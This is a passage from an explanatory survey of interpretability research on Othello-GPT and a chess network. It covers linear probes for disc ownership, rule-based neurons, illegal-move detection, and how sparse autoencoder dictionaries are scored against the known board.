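In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how networks learn new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled transcripts. They then recorded its answers for other transcripts, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network extrapolates by board, transcripts that reach the same board should always get the same answer, while those that reach different boards should agree only by chance.

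In ordinary games, two transcripts that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by recognising reordered moves. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers chose one board that many ten-move openings reach, and used all 210 of those openings and their shorter beginnings as inputs. The full openings all contain the same ten moves, so recognising a reordering no longer helps.

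They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, including a 12-layer transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the transformer scored 0.703 for giving the same answer to the same board and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer more likely to use the board on a new task.

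Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, so they compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that did not. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest. The other four networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves too, by 0.09 to 0.28. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. When the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched those of the true board.

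This is evidence that the network tends to group boards by legal moves, but not that it does so strictly. A network that treated all boards with the same legal moves alike would score 0 on those pairs, well below 0.458. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more similar in other ways, so a network that extrapolated from overall similarity could show the same gap. The inputs also all lead to a single ten-move board, so they cover a tiny part of the game.

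The method also cannot distinguish absolute from relative boards. Vafa and colleagues point out that it depends only on which transcripts lead to the same state, so it gives the same result for equivalent descriptions of that state.

### Changing the rules and keeping the moves

In the experiments so far, a transcript always leads to one board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on several games that share a set of move tokens, so the same transcript can lead to different boards. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of an outflanked run flip. DelFlank starts from a different arrangement, allows any move next to one of the mover's own discs, and removes outflanked discs from the board. A third variant, Iago, keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

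The networks were the same size as Othello-GPT. Each was trained on 20 million games of one kind, or 40 million split evenly between two kinds. For every kind of game, linear probes could read whether a square was mine, theirs or empty. This fits the symmetry argument, because swapping the colours and the side to move leaves the legal moves unchanged in all of these games. But Chawla and colleagues didn't train probes for black and white, so their results don't compare the two descriptions.

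In the networks trained on two games, the researchers compared the two games' probe directions for the same square and owner. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between normal Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between normal Othello and DelFlank, it was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other. For Iago, it was only 0.03 before rotation but 0.98 after. Rotation can raise the similarity of even random directions to about 0.68, which is well below the rotated scores for DelFlank and Iago.

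Editing the board with directions from the other game changed the predicted moves nearly as well as editing it with the matching directions. Chawla and colleagues caution that they changed the activations at all eight layers at once, which may be more than necessary. Still, the result suggests that one representation of ownership works for both games.

The shared representation raises a problem when a transcript is legal in both normal Othello and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards, because the network's predictions then depend on how much weight it gives each game. From the fifth layer on, a probe could estimate with about 90% accuracy which game was being played. Steering a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers shifted probability between the two games' moves. Among moves that were legal in only one of the games, steering one way raised normal Othello's share of the probability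 from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.01. The network thus uses a variable that its predictions require but that isn't part of either board.

The DelFlank board is of almost no use for predicting legal moves in a long transcript that is also legal in normal Othello. Such a transcript is almost certainly normal Othello, because of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still legal in normal Othello after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one or so after twelve. On transcripts legal in both games, the DelFlank probes got only about 67% of squares right at the fifth layer, while the probes for normal Othello got about 99%. The rules determine both boards completely, but the network hardly keeps track of the DelFlank one. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probes' accuracy to 77%, so the network could recover part of that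 board.

### Why a network might keep more than it needs

Networks trained on normal Othello clearly store more than the next prediction requires, although the DelFlank result might suggest otherwise. The ownership probes of Nanda and colleagues get over 99% of squares right in the later layers, which must include many discs that don't affect the current legal moves, like the one on square 4 above. (This figure is an average over whole games, so it is weaker evidence about the last few moves, where the most discs are irrelevant.) Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and strong similarities between the board features of different models.

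Even the results of Vafa and colleagues partly support this. In their later paper, they also fine-tuned networks to predict whether black or white has more discs on the board, which the legal moves don't determine. The transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So learning to predict moves had given the network information about the board beyond which moves were legal, even though the network showed no bias towards the board when the labels were random.

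One possible reason is that storing the owner of a disc that doesn't yet affect the legal moves helps the network predict later ones. At each layer, attention makes what the network has computed at earlier positions available at later ones. Training adds up the errors over the whole game, so it can adjust the computation at move 20 to improve the prediction at move 40. This can't be the full explanation, because each transfer between positions takes a layer, and eight layers are too few to pass a board along from move to move through a whole game. At most positions, the network must compute much of the board from the transcript.

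Tracking every disc may also be simpler than working out which ones matter. The network applies the same weights at every position, and a disc that is irrelevant in one game may matter in the next. Othello-GPT has room to track them all, since two directions per square take up only 128 of its 512 dimensions and it has no other task to learn.

Readers of Nanda's original write-up disagreed about whether training would eventually remove the unnecessary information. One argued that networks trained to win a deterministic game must in the limit converge on equally good play, and will then ignore anything on the board that doesn't affect the result, even if they receive the board as input. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first turn, the best player would press it and learn nothing about discs. Another reader objected that real training stops well before that limit. Many different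 sets of weights can also produce the same perfect play, some by tracking the board and others by using shortcuts, so convergence on perfect play doesn't determine which of them training will find. The first reader agreed that most networks trained on harder problems would probably keep some of this information, but expected smaller networks distilled from them to lose it.

The objection is more convincing for Othello-GPT, because non-linear probes for colour showed that its activations still contain the one bit that no legal move depends on. The championship network, which the first reader cited as a case where training had already discarded much of the board, may never have learned the full board. It learned to imitate strong players, not to maximise wins, and it saw far fewer games than the network trained on random moves.

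## What does the network represent besides who holds each square?

Linear probes can read from Othello-GPT's residual stream whether each square is mine, theirs or empty. Researchers have also found other variables there, at least one of which is probably simpler than its name suggests. Some of these variables seem to be intermediate steps in computing the board state, and others seem to be computed from it.

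### Empty means not yet played

"Empty" is one of the three labels in the ownership probe, but the network computes it differently from the other two. The network has to account for flips to determine who owns a disc, but it can determine whether a square is empty just by checking whether the square's token has appeared in the transcript, because discs never leave the board.

Nanda and colleagues found this check in the network's weights. They took the learned vector for a move, such as A4, and multiplied it by the matrices that a first-layer attention head uses to copy information to later positions. The result is the vector that the head passes on after someone plays A4. They compared it with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Cao and colleagues note that random directions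 in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign. The direction for "empty" is therefore close to a direction for "not yet played".

The timing fits as well. Across 1,000 test games, the probe separated empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it. The lower figure takes very little information to reach. Before any attention, the residual stream contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. Given only those two facts and the knowledge that the four centre squares are always filled, the best simple strategy is to call all the other squares empty for about the first half of the game and filled after that, which is right about 77% of the time. So the first attention layer supplies nearly all of the network's record of earlier moves.

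*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note on the same network, gives a similar account for one square in one game, then generalises it. The token's own vector marks the square that a player has just filled, and some first-layer heads pass this information to later positions.

The network also uses the "empty" direction. To test this, Nanda and colleagues added a square's "empty" direction to the residual stream when that square held a disc, which should erase the disc. They worked out which moves would be legal on the edited board, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that appeared. The network averaged 0.02 errors per position, compared with 2.73 when they left the activations unchanged.

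### Which discs the last move flipped

Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to tell which discs the latest move had flipped. Most squares don't flip on any given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of squares marked as flipped that had flipped) and recall (the share of flipped squares that the probe marked). The F1 score rises from 75% at the first of eight depths to 95% at the fourth and peaks at 97% at the sixth.

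This variable determines whether a disc's ownership label changes after a move. If the move leaves the disc alone, its label switches between "mine" and "theirs", because its colour stays the same while the turn passes. If the move flips the disc, it is "theirs" both before and after. Before the move it belongs to the opponent of the player moving, and afterwards it belongs to that player, but the opponent is now the one to move. In the opening C4, C3, the disc on D4 changes colour twice and is "theirs" throughout. The disc on E4 stays black during White's reply, and its label changes from "theirs" to "mine".

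The previous board, the latest move and the list of flipped discs are enough to update every square's label. A program would make this update after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't repeat it 59 times. Nanda and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that the network represents which discs are flipped, and they regard this as a hint about how the network computes the board.

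The researchers also tested whether the "flipped" direction affects the network's predictions. They picked a random disc that the latest move had flipped, subtracted its "flipped" direction, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. This reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, or by about 71%. Editing a disc's ownership directly removes about 96% of the errors.

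It's not clear that the network uses "flipped" separately from ownership, though. Every disc that has just flipped is "theirs", so the two directions could overlap, and subtracting one could weaken the other. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) removed the overlap by making the "flipped" direction orthogonal to the "yours" direction. Nanda and colleagues do not describe doing this.

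There is better evidence that the network updates ownership when discs flip. Cao and colleagues compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, one of which flipped exactly one disc while the other left that disc alone. Across 1,000 pairs, the probe's score for "mine" over "theirs" on that disc differed by an average of 14 logits, a factor of more than a million in the odds. The record of disc placements that Garg tested ignores flips and gets about 80% of squares right. A linear ownership probe on the network got 98.6% right, so the network must be accounting for most flips.

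### Correct moves before a correct board

If Othello-GPT always worked out the whole board before the legal moves, the correct moves should never appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues checked this for each position in their test games. They applied an ownership probe at every layer and noted the first layer where it got all 64 squares right. They also took the network's final matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into move scores, and applied it to every layer's vector. They then noted the first layer where the *N* highest-scoring moves were exactly the *N* legal ones.

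From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. In some positions the probes never found a completely correct board.

Getting all 64 squares right is a strict test, because a probe that is right about 99% of squares, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only 53% of the time. The network might have represented every disc it needed while the probe misread an irrelevant one. Nanda and colleagues tried two easier criteria, one requiring the probe to get only 90% of the squares right and the other requiring only the discs that make each legal move legal. Even then, the legal moves sometimes appeared in the network before the board did.

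A simpler explanation is that legal moves get easier to predict as the board fills up. Suppose five squares are empty and four of them are legal. A network that ranks the empty squares above the filled ones, but in random order, has a one in five chance of getting the top four right. If all five are legal, it always gets the top five right. The network can identify the empty squares after its first attention layer, long before it has computed who owns every disc. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may combine this with other simple features, such as whether a square is on the border.

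The late-game predictions still depend on the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited ownership in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They consider two explanations. The network may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, or it may make a rough prediction early and use the board to refine it in later layers. Its predictions do improve gradually, with the top move illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 7.9% after the fourth and 0.1% after the last.

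The ownership probes become less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network stops tracking some discs because it has an easier way to find the moves, or learned that easier way because it cannot track the discs well.

### Rules for small parts of the board

How does Othello-GPT work out who owns each disc in the first place? *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one piece of the answer, found by tracing a single square in a single game and then checking other games:

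*If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

The four squares form a straight line from the edge of the board to the centre. D4 is one of the starting squares, so the rule doesn't need to check that it is filled. Any discs the move captured along this line are now "theirs". But the rule doesn't check who owned the discs, so it sometimes pushes them the wrong way. The table lists the possibilities, labelling discs throughout from the view of the player who moves after A4.

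| B4, C4, D4 before | B4, C4, D4 after | Number that are "theirs" after |
|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs | 3 |
| mine, theirs, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs | 3 |
| mine, theirs, mine | theirs, theirs, mine | 2 |
| theirs, theirs, theirs | no change | 3 |
| theirs, theirs, mine | no change | 2 |
| theirs, mine, theirs | no change | 2 |
| theirs, mine, mine | no change | 1 |
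| mine, mine, mine | depends on the discs beyond D4 | 3 or 0 |

If these eight cases were equally common, "theirs" would be the right answer for between 67% and 79% of the three squares. That is useful but far from reliable, so other parts of the network would have to correct the mistakes. The note suggests that Othello-GPT computes the board by adding up many such rules, but leaves this unverified. On this view, the network has learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, many only approximately right, instead of one general procedure for playing out a game.

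Rules like this can also turn a board into legal moves. The neuron that Nanda studied in his original investigation roughly follows one:

*If C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine, then C1 is legal.*

The pattern can also be longer on the same diagonal. If D2 and E3 are both theirs and F4 is mine, C1 is also legal, and so on up to H6. C1 has 16 such patterns, counting every possible length in every direction: six up the column, four along the row to the right and one to the left, four on the long diagonal and one on the short one. C1 is legal exactly when at least one of them is present. The 60 playable squares have 960 patterns in total, an average of 16 each.

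The rule for A4 is a rough guide to who owns a disc, while the rule for C1 is part of the definition of a legal move. If a network had neurons for all 960 patterns and combined them correctly, it would find every legal move without error, as long as it had the board right. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in its feed-forward network, which is enough for all 960 patterns.

### How many neurons follow rules?

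Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such neurons systematically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from facts about the board: the state of each square, the latest move and which discs it flipped. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, and these trees could use at most four in a row. Each path to a high predicted activation is a list of conditions joined by AND. Joining these lists with OR gives a rule of the same form as the legality rule for C1.

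Singh and colleagues count a neuron as rule-based if its tree explains more than 70% of the variance in its activation. In the sixth of the eight layers, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) meet this threshold. Rule-based neurons are most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network seems to compute legal moves. The first five layers seem to build a representation of the board in a more distributed way. Singh and colleagues left the last layer out of their replacement experiment because simple rules describe it poorly.

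The trees miss some neurons that do follow rules. A pattern with three of the opponent's discs in a row involves at least five squares: the empty one, the three discs and the mover's own disc at the end. A tree limited to four questions can't check them all. Even a good fit shows only that the tree can predict when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does for the network.

Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first replaced the activations of rule-based neurons across several layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they then removed these neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance fell sharply, especially for the sixth and seventh layers.

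The other test was more specific. For each playable square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They then zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one of the patterns. If the trees are right, the network should give the move a lower probability when that pattern makes it legal than when only the other pattern does.

| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
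|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Falls below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The effect is clearly stronger for the matching pattern. The control pattern also shows a noticeable drop, which makes sense if some of the selected neurons respond to both patterns. The test worked less well in the middle 4×4 squares, perhaps because the neurons there have more behaviour in common. But even for the squares outside the middle, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms that predict the same moves.

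### Legal moves and three ways to break the rules

Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations also reveal that a move has broken the rules. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds:

- moves onto a filled square
- moves onto an empty square that would flip nothing for either player
- moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn

From 800 games, researchers made sets of transcripts that were identical except for the last move, which was either the real one or an illegal substitute. They fed these to the network and trained linear probes on the activations at the last move. On games outside the training set, one probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Another classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

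The probes did worst on moves onto filled squares, with an F1 score of 0.64. That's surprising, because this rule is the easiest to check and the network has the necessary information after its first attention layer. Perhaps the network never marks such moves as violations. All of its training games were legal, so training never rewarded it for flagging a past move as illegal. The probes may instead detect side effects, such as unusual activations after a move that doesn't fit the board.

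The probe could also use a shortcut, because the move and its number in the sequence give some indication of the class even without the rest of the transcript. Early in a game, the filled squares are near the centre, while the empty squares where nobody can flip anything tend to be further out. Cao and colleagues trained separate probes for each square, which removes most of this shortcut, but they used them only to study the directions and did not report the probes' accuracy on new games.

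They found that the directions for the three violations point away from each other, and they attribute this to each move belonging to only one class. But this isn't strong evidence for that explanation, because they first subtracted the average of the four class directions from each one. The four resulting vectors therefore add up to zero, and if they have equal lengths, the average cosine similarity between pairs must be −1/3.

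Cao and colleagues also found a signal that requires no labels. The residual stream usually changes less between two consecutive moves when the second is illegal, possibly because many illegal moves flip nothing and so leave less of the board to update. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, a detector based on this change ranks them correctly about 68% of the time. They have not yet tested whether editing the activations along any of these directions changes the network's behaviour, so we don't know whether the network uses them.

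### Do some latents detect stable discs?

Strong Othello players value stable discs, which nobody can flip for the rest of the game. A corner disc is always stable because no line has squares on both sides of it. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports sparse autoencoder latents that seem to detect stability. This would be interesting in a network trained on random moves, because stability matters mostly for strategy.

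They labelled the discs in 104,000 positions using a simplified definition of stability. A disc counts as stable if it is in a corner, if it is on an edge next to a stable disc, or if all eight of its neighbours are stable discs. They looked for latents that are more active when a particular square holds a stable disc. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that the latent is more active in a random stable case than in a random unstable one. The best scores, up to 0.95, came from the second layer, and most of the latents that passed their threshold were in the second to fourth layers.

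The definition is wrong for some edge discs, because a stable disc only protects a neighbouring edge disc of its own colour. Suppose that A1 holds a black disc, B1 holds a white one and C1 is empty. The white disc is on an edge next to a stable disc, so it counts as stable, but Black can flip it immediately by playing C1.

The latents may also detect something simpler, such as whether a corner is filled. The 20 best scores in the second layer are all for edge squares, and the top two are for corners. A corner disc is always stable, so "this corner holds a stable disc" means the same as "this corner is filled", which the network can compute from the transcript. One latent scores 0.95 for a corner, and its score falls steadily along the edge, to 0.91 for the next square and 0.85 for the sixth. We would expect this pattern if the latent detected only whether the corner was filled, because under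 this definition the discs beside a corner usually become stable only after someone fills the corner.

Other latents pass the threshold for as many as 26 squares at once. These could reflect how far the game has progressed, since more discs become stable over time. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between training runs and that the latents may represent parts of stability, such as filled corners and edges, rather than stability itself. The researchers didn't test the effect of changing these latents.

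### A board model or many partial rules?

These results could mean that Othello-GPT computes a model of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. They could also mean that it applies many partial rules that together imply most of the board, without a general procedure for playing the game that ties them together.

If the network has a board model, we should be able to decode every square, including those that don't affect the next move, and editing the network's representation of a square should change its predictions to match the edited board. Both are very nearly true. Nanda and colleagues point out that editing works even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't just be using memorized positions.

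The network also seems to store only one copy of the board, at least in linear form. Singh and colleagues trained an ownership probe on the sixth layer that was right for 99.4% of squares. After they removed the probe's directions from the activations, a newly trained probe was only 33% accurate, oddly worse than always answering "empty". Lee and colleagues found that a single small code for ownership works for every square, which also suggests that the network stores the board in a regular format.

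If the network relies on partial rules, many neurons should respond to small parts of the board, and removing them should affect some moves more than others. Its estimate of the board should also start rough and improve as later layers correct earlier mistakes. These predictions hold too, although a network that uses a general procedure spread over several layers could also improve its estimate gradually.

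Much of the evidence fits both readings. A neuron that detects "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs, E3 is mine" is a partial rule, but it is also what a network would need to find legal moves from a board model. Edits also work on impossible boards, but this doesn't rule out partial rules, because each legality pattern depends on a single line of squares and works the same way whether or not the rest of the board could occur in a real game.

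The readings are compatible if the network uses approximate rules to work out the board and exact ones to find the moves. The board is then a real intermediate result, even though nothing in the network resembles a program that places a disc and flips the ones it traps. This explanation does not cover some late-game positions, where the network finds the right moves before it has the right board. Some of those moves probably come from simpler features, such as which squares are still empty. That would also fit Vafa and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained on Othello tends to group boards by their legal moves.

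The main disagreement is about how the network computes flips. The rule for A4 is an example of how one neuron contributes, and Singh and colleagues locate that neuron in the second layer. But one example can't show that thousands of similar rules produce the whole board, and their trees describe neurons best in the layers that predict moves, after the network has computed most of the board.

Maar proposes, as a rough approximation, that attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier positions in the transcript. He also had a theory that the feed-forward layers detect flips using rules, each of which checks for a certain number of "mine" discs in one direction followed by a "yours" disc. His experiments disproved that theory, which he considers mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons compute the board with simple rules. Singh and colleagues accept that the mechanisms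 that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next are not rule-based, and their method does not cover them.

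## How is a learned dictionary scored against a game board?

Researchers found the variables in the previous section by looking for them with probes, decision trees or close study of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder isn't told which variables to look for. It learns a dictionary of thousands of latents, and researchers then have to judge how good the dictionary is. Karvonen and colleagues did this by comparing dictionaries with the known board. They trained more than 500 dictionaries on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network, using the residual stream after the sixth layer, and scored each dictionary on coverage and board reconstruction.

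### From a board to a list of labels

Both scores use a list of yes-or-no properties of the board state as labels. A program can compute these labels for every position, so nobody has to inspect latents by hand.

Karvonen and colleagues use two families of labels. The first records which piece stands on which square. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting colours separately, and 64 squares, which makes 768 labels. Othello has two kinds of disc and the same number of squares, which makes 128.

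The other family covers chess strategy. Its concepts include whether the player to move is in check, may still castle, still has both bishops or has a piece pinned in front of the king. Most of these concepts have one label for the whole board, but "threatened squares" and "legal moves" have one for each square, so the family has 140 labels. The researchers chose them from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier interpretability work on the chess program AlphaZero.

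They made no strategy list for Othello because Othello-GPT learned from random moves. "Legal moves" belongs to the strategy family, so the main Othello scores leave it out, even though legal moves are the one thing the network learned to predict. In a post about the project, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen mentions that he also compared dictionaries on legal Othello moves.

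### Coverage

A label is either true or false, while a latent's activation can be any non-negative number, so the researchers first turn each latent into a switch. They estimate the highest activation that latent *i* ever reaches, which the post says they did on 256,000 tokens, and choose a fraction *t*. The latent counts as "on" for an activation vector *x* when

*f*ᵢ(*x*) > *t* × (maximum of *f*ᵢ)

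With *t* = 0, the latent is on whenever it is active at all, while with *t* = 0.5 it is on only when its activation exceeds half its maximum.

Each switch can now serve as a classifier for any label. Its precision *P* is how often the label is true when the latent is on, and its recall *R* is how often the latent is on when the label is true. As before, the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

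For every label *g* in the list *G*, the researchers find the latent with the highest F1 score, then average these best scores:

Coverage = (1/|*G*|) × Σ over *g* of [ max over *i* of F1(latent *i* at threshold *t*, label *g*) ]

They repeat this for ten values of *t*, from 0 to 0.9, and keep the best result. The best *t* is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

The paper's formula picks the best threshold *t* separately for each label, but its text describes choosing one *t* for the whole list. Cao and colleagues, who reuse the scores, use a single threshold, while *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) chooses one per label for its chess networks. Separate thresholds can raise the score but never lower it, so results from the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

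Latents that match no label do not lower a dictionary's score. A dictionary with 8,192 latents could use 128 of them to reach full coverage of the 128 Othello labels, even if nobody could interpret the other 8,064.

### Board reconstruction

According to Karvonen's post, another researcher had earlier searched an Othello dictionary for latents that detect the state of a single square with both high precision and high recall, and found them for only 33 of the 192 possible square states. Karvonen and his colleagues required only high precision, partly because of research on chess experts, who remember realistic positions very well but not random arrangements of pieces. This suggests that experts store familiar patterns instead of separate squares, and a network might do the same.

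A latent for a pattern is on only when the whole pattern is present, so it misses many positions where one of the pieces stands on its square without the others. When it is on, though, it reliably indicates every piece in the pattern. The reconstruction rule makes use of this:

1. On 1,000 training games, find every label that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95, and attach those labels to the latent. A latent can have several labels or none.
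2. On 1,000 held-out games, predict that a label is true whenever at least one latent carrying it is on. Otherwise, predict that it is false.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, compute the F1 score, and average over positions. Try all ten thresholds and keep the best score.

Karvonen gives the example of latent 172 in one of the chess dictionaries. When this latent is active at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop is on g4 79% of the time. When its activation is above half its maximum, the bishop is on g4 98% of the time. The latent therefore gets only the knight label at a threshold of 0 and both labels at a threshold of 0.5, but it counts as active less often at the higher threshold.

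A single latent can put a piece on the predicted board by itself, so false positives from different latents add up. This is a reason to require high precision, although Karvonen calls the exact threshold of 0.95 arbitrary. Cao and colleagues also require a latent to have predicted a label on at least ten positions, which guards against latents that look precise only because they rarely activate. They compute one F1 score from all squares and positions together instead of averaging over boards.

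### Three latents and two squares

A small example shows how the two scores can come apart. Suppose that we care about only two labels, "white knight on f3" and "white pawn on e4", and that a dictionary has three latents. Latent 1 detects the configuration with both pieces in place. The others each detect one piece without the other. We test them on 40 positions:

| Position | Number | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
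|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and pawn | 10 | on | off | off |
| Knight only | 10 | off | on | off |
| Pawn only | 10 | off | off | on |
| Neither | 10 | off | off | off |

The knight is on f3 in 20 positions. Latent 1 is on in 10 of them and nowhere else, so for the knight label its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Its F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Latent 2 gets the same score for the knight, and latent 3 gets 0. The best score for the knight is therefore 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the pawn, so coverage is 0.67.

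For reconstruction, latent 1 carries both labels, latent 2 carries the knight label and latent 3 carries the pawn label, all with a precision of 1. Whenever a piece is on its square, exactly one latent carrying its label is on. The rule recovers all 40 pieces and adds no others, so the reconstruction score is 1.

Coverage falls further when more latents share a label. If *k* perfectly precise latents divide a label's positions equally among themselves, each has a recall of 1/*k*, and the best F1 score is

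2 × (1/*k*) / (1 + 1/*k*) = 2 / (*k* + 1)

This is 0.5 for three latents and 0.2 for nine, while reconstruction stays at 1 throughout.

Training can produce such a dictionary even if the network doesn't store configurations of pieces. Suppose the network has one direction for the knight and a perpendicular one for the pawn, both of length 1. A dictionary with exactly these two directions would reconstruct every activation and have a coverage of 1. When both pieces are present, its two latents each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Over the 40 positions, the total is 10 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 40.

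The dictionary with three latents can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Its direction for the configuration lies halfway between the other two, so an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 reproduces their sum. Its activations total 10 × 1.41 + 20 × 1 ≈ 34. Standard training penalises this total, so it would favour the three latents even though the network's features match the two labels exactly. The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of squares, so a real dictionary has room only for common ones. Still, low coverage alone doesn't show whether the network or the dictionary's training combined the pieces.

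Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. Suppose a latent is on in all 20 positions with the knight and in 2 without it. Its precision is 20/22 = 0.91 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.95, which is excellent for coverage. But its precision is below the 0.95 needed for a label, so the latent contributes nothing to reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found higher coverage than reconstruction for a few of the strategy concepts and explain it this way.

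### Scoring only on White's turns

The main text of the paper defines the Othello labels by colour, as black or white discs on each square. According to an appendix, the researchers scored "mine" and "yours" instead, because Nanda and colleagues had shown that linear probes work for ownership and not for colour. The latents the researchers could interpret in their own dictionaries also typically described the board relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned" in chess.

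The two descriptions of the labels are compatible because the activations come only from the token just before White's move. White is therefore always the side to move, so every disc labelled "mine" is white and every disc labelled "yours" is black.

In chess, this choice also determines where in the transcript to measure. The network reads games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. A full stop follows each move number and comes just before White's move, so the researchers score the board at every full stop. They avoid other characters partly because there is no clear board state halfway through a move, for example at the "f" in "Nf3".

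To use only White's turns in Othello, Cao and colleagues always replay the game to find out whose turn it is. The transcripts don't record passes, so an odd or even move number doesn't reliably show which player is moving.

Scoring only White's turns is a sensible way to avoid a complication, but the scores can't show whether a latent detects colour or ownership, because "D4 is white" and "D4 is mine" are the same label on those turns. If the scoring of colour labels had covered both players' turns, a perfect detector of "D4 is mine" would have been right about colour only around half the time.

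Ownership may not be the only variable that the chess network represents relative to the player to move. Karvonen and colleagues show a latent that is active for a knight on e2 in one game, with Black to move, and for a knight on e7 in another, with White to move. They suggest that the latent detects an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. If they are right, the network represents some squares by their distance from each player's side of the board. On White's turns alone, this latent would look like an ordinary detector for a black knight on e7.

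### What the researchers leave out of the score

Karvonen and colleagues don't score empty squares in either game. In chess, they also leave out pieces on their starting squares, because many of these can be guessed from how far the game has progressed. They tested the effect of this exclusion with a dictionary trained on activations after the chess network's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 without these pieces and 0.52 with them.

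So including pieces that haven't moved would have made a dictionary with almost no information about the board look half successful. The choice makes little difference for linear probes on the sixth layer, whose F1 score is 0.99 with the starting and empty squares and 0.98 without them.

### The results

The table gives the best scores for labels that record which piece is on which square. As a baseline, the researchers also trained dictionaries on copies of the two networks with random weights.

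| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Each dictionary score is the highest that any dictionary achieved, so the coverage and reconstruction scores in a row may come from different dictionaries. An appendix gives lower scores for the same chess labels, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and it isn't clear why they differ.

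The reconstruction scores are the most convincing part of the table. Without any labels during training, the dictionaries separated out enough information to rebuild most of the board with a simple rule. The comparison with random networks shows that this depends on what the networks learned. For Othello, the baseline score of 0.08 requires very little information. On White's turns, Black has just placed a disc, so a latent that detects "the last move was C4" also predicts with certainty that C4 is "yours". If the rule recovers only this disc on a board with *n* discs, the F1 score is 2/(*n* + 1), which averages about 0.085 over White's turns in a full game.

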